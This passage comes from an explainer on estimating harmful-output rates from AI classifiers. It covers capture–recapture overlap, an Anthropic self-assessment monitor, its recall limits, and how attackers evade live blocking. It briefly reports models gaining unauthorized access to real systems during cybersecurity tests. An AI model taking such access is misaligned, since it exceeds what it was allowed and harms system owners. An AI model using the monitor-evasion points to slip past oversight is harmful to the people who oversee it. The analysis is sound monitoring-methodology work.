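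An analyst can express the dependence between the two classifiers as an odds ratio, θ. This is the second classifier's odds of catching a harmful conversation that the first one caught, divided by its odds of catching one that the first one missed. The number missed by both is then 400 × θ.

| θ | Missed by both | All harmful | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 200 | 4,800 | 0.48% |
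| 1 (independent) | 400 | 5,000 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 800 | 5,400 | 0.54% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 6,600 | 0.66% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 8,600 | 0.86% |

Like the sensitivity parameters for hidden factors, θ can't be estimated from the counts and has to be set using other information. Values above 1 are likely when both classifiers were trained on the same examples or share an underlying model. Values below 1 are possible if the company built the second classifier specifically to catch what the first one misses, which makes the overlap unusually small and the estimate too high.

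Applying the formula separately to each language or product removes dependence caused by those recorded differences. It can't remove dependence caused by disguised wording unless disguised conversations are marked in the log, and even then the second classifier in the example found no disguised cases to compare. A third classifier would show how strongly the other two overlap among the conversations it finds, but all three could still miss the same kinds of conversations.

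*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for incidents in its cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic began scanning 481 million transcripts, it knew of four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The scan found all four again and no others of similar or worse severity. This overlap looks reassuring because capture–recapture, taken at face value, would give a total of four cases, with none missed.

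Four rediscoveries are weak evidence, though. A scan with a recall of 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time. The incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have shared features that made them all easy to find. Both searches could have missed a different kind of incident.

### Anthropic's self-assessment study

Running a second classifier over all traffic is usually expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, and whether it refused. It also gives a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

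The method takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports that it adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model, whereas some separate safety classifiers add nearly a quarter.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

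#### Recall against another classifier

The 78% is a recall figure, but its denominator is the stronger classifier's flags, not all harmful conversations. To see how much this matters, let the stronger classifier flag 5,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. Self-assessment flags 3,900 of these. Its recall for all harm depends on the mistakes of the stronger classifier:

| Mistakes of the stronger classifier | All harmful | Caught by self-assessment | Recall for all harm |
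|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 3,900 | 78% |
| Misses 2,000 harmful conversations, of which self-assessment catches 200 | 7,000 | 4,100 | 59% |
| Flags 1,000 harmless conversations, none of which self-assessment flags | 4,000 | 3,900 | 98% |

The true figure could therefore be lower or higher than 78%. A company that divides its confirmed cases by 0.78 to estimate all harm assumes that the stronger classifier's mistakes don't affect the result.

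If the stronger classifier also determined what counted as a false positive, the 1% false positive rate would include any harmful conversations that only self-assessment caught. At that rate, self-assessment would flag about 9,950 of the 995,000 conversations that the stronger classifier did not flag. If 200 of those 9,950 were harmful, as in the second row of the table, the test would count all 200 as false positives. Human review of these disagreements would be especially informative because it could reveal harm that the stronger classifier missed.

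凤凰网 reports that Claude learned from example assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that later training rewarded priority scores close to that model's. Claude will therefore probably miss harm that Mythos Preview doesn't recognize. Treating the two models as independent classifiers in a capture–recapture estimate would make the estimated total too low, because training increased their overlap.

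One experiment suggests that self-assessment can generalize beyond its training examples. When the researchers removed cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at about 80% to 90% or higher. This is good evidence that the model can recognize a familiar kind of harm without specific training, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds, because the researchers could only test categories they already knew how to label.

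Recall also rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. Higher recall helps detect misuse, but because each model assesses its own conversations, a new release can bring more confirmed cases even if harm has not increased. A company comparing two models' harmful-output rates should have one fixed model assess both sets of conversations.

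#### Requests, outputs and compromised judgment

A flag from self-assessment means the request was potentially harmful, and Claude may have refused it. If Claude had refused 3,000 of the 3,900 flagged requests, and refusals contain no harmful output, at most 900 of those conversations would count toward the harmful-output rate.

Recall could also be lower for harmful outputs than for harmful requests. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that persuades the model to cooperate may also distort its assessment of the exchange. A separate classifier is at least isolated from that influence. If O'Shei is right, self-assessment is least reliable in conversations where an attacker has already succeeded, which matter most for the rate. The 78% figure doesn't show whether this happens, because it covers potentially harmful conversations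 in general. A direct test would measure recall only on conversations where people have confirmed a harmful answer.

Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background and doesn't use it to block requests. 凤凰网 reports that when researchers tested it for live blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording was blocked and try again. Attackers can't see what background monitoring flags, so its recall should decline more slowly as users adapt.

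#### Misuse that other methods had missed

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. In September 2026, it also led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

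These finds prove that the earlier methods missed some harmful use. They can also lower an earlier method's measured recall. If a company knows of 5,000 harmful conversations and its classifier flagged 4,000 of them, recall appears to be 80%. When a new method finds 1,000 more that the classifier missed, measured recall falls to 67%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The next method might lower it again, so recall measured against known harm is best read as an upper limit.

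The cases found this way are less informative about how much harm remains. Each night the system groups flags by organization, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. This procedure is good at finding one customer with 100,000 violations but much less likely to find 100,000 users with one violation each. People would have to read some conversations that no classifier had flagged, as in a random audit, to find out how common such scattered violations are.
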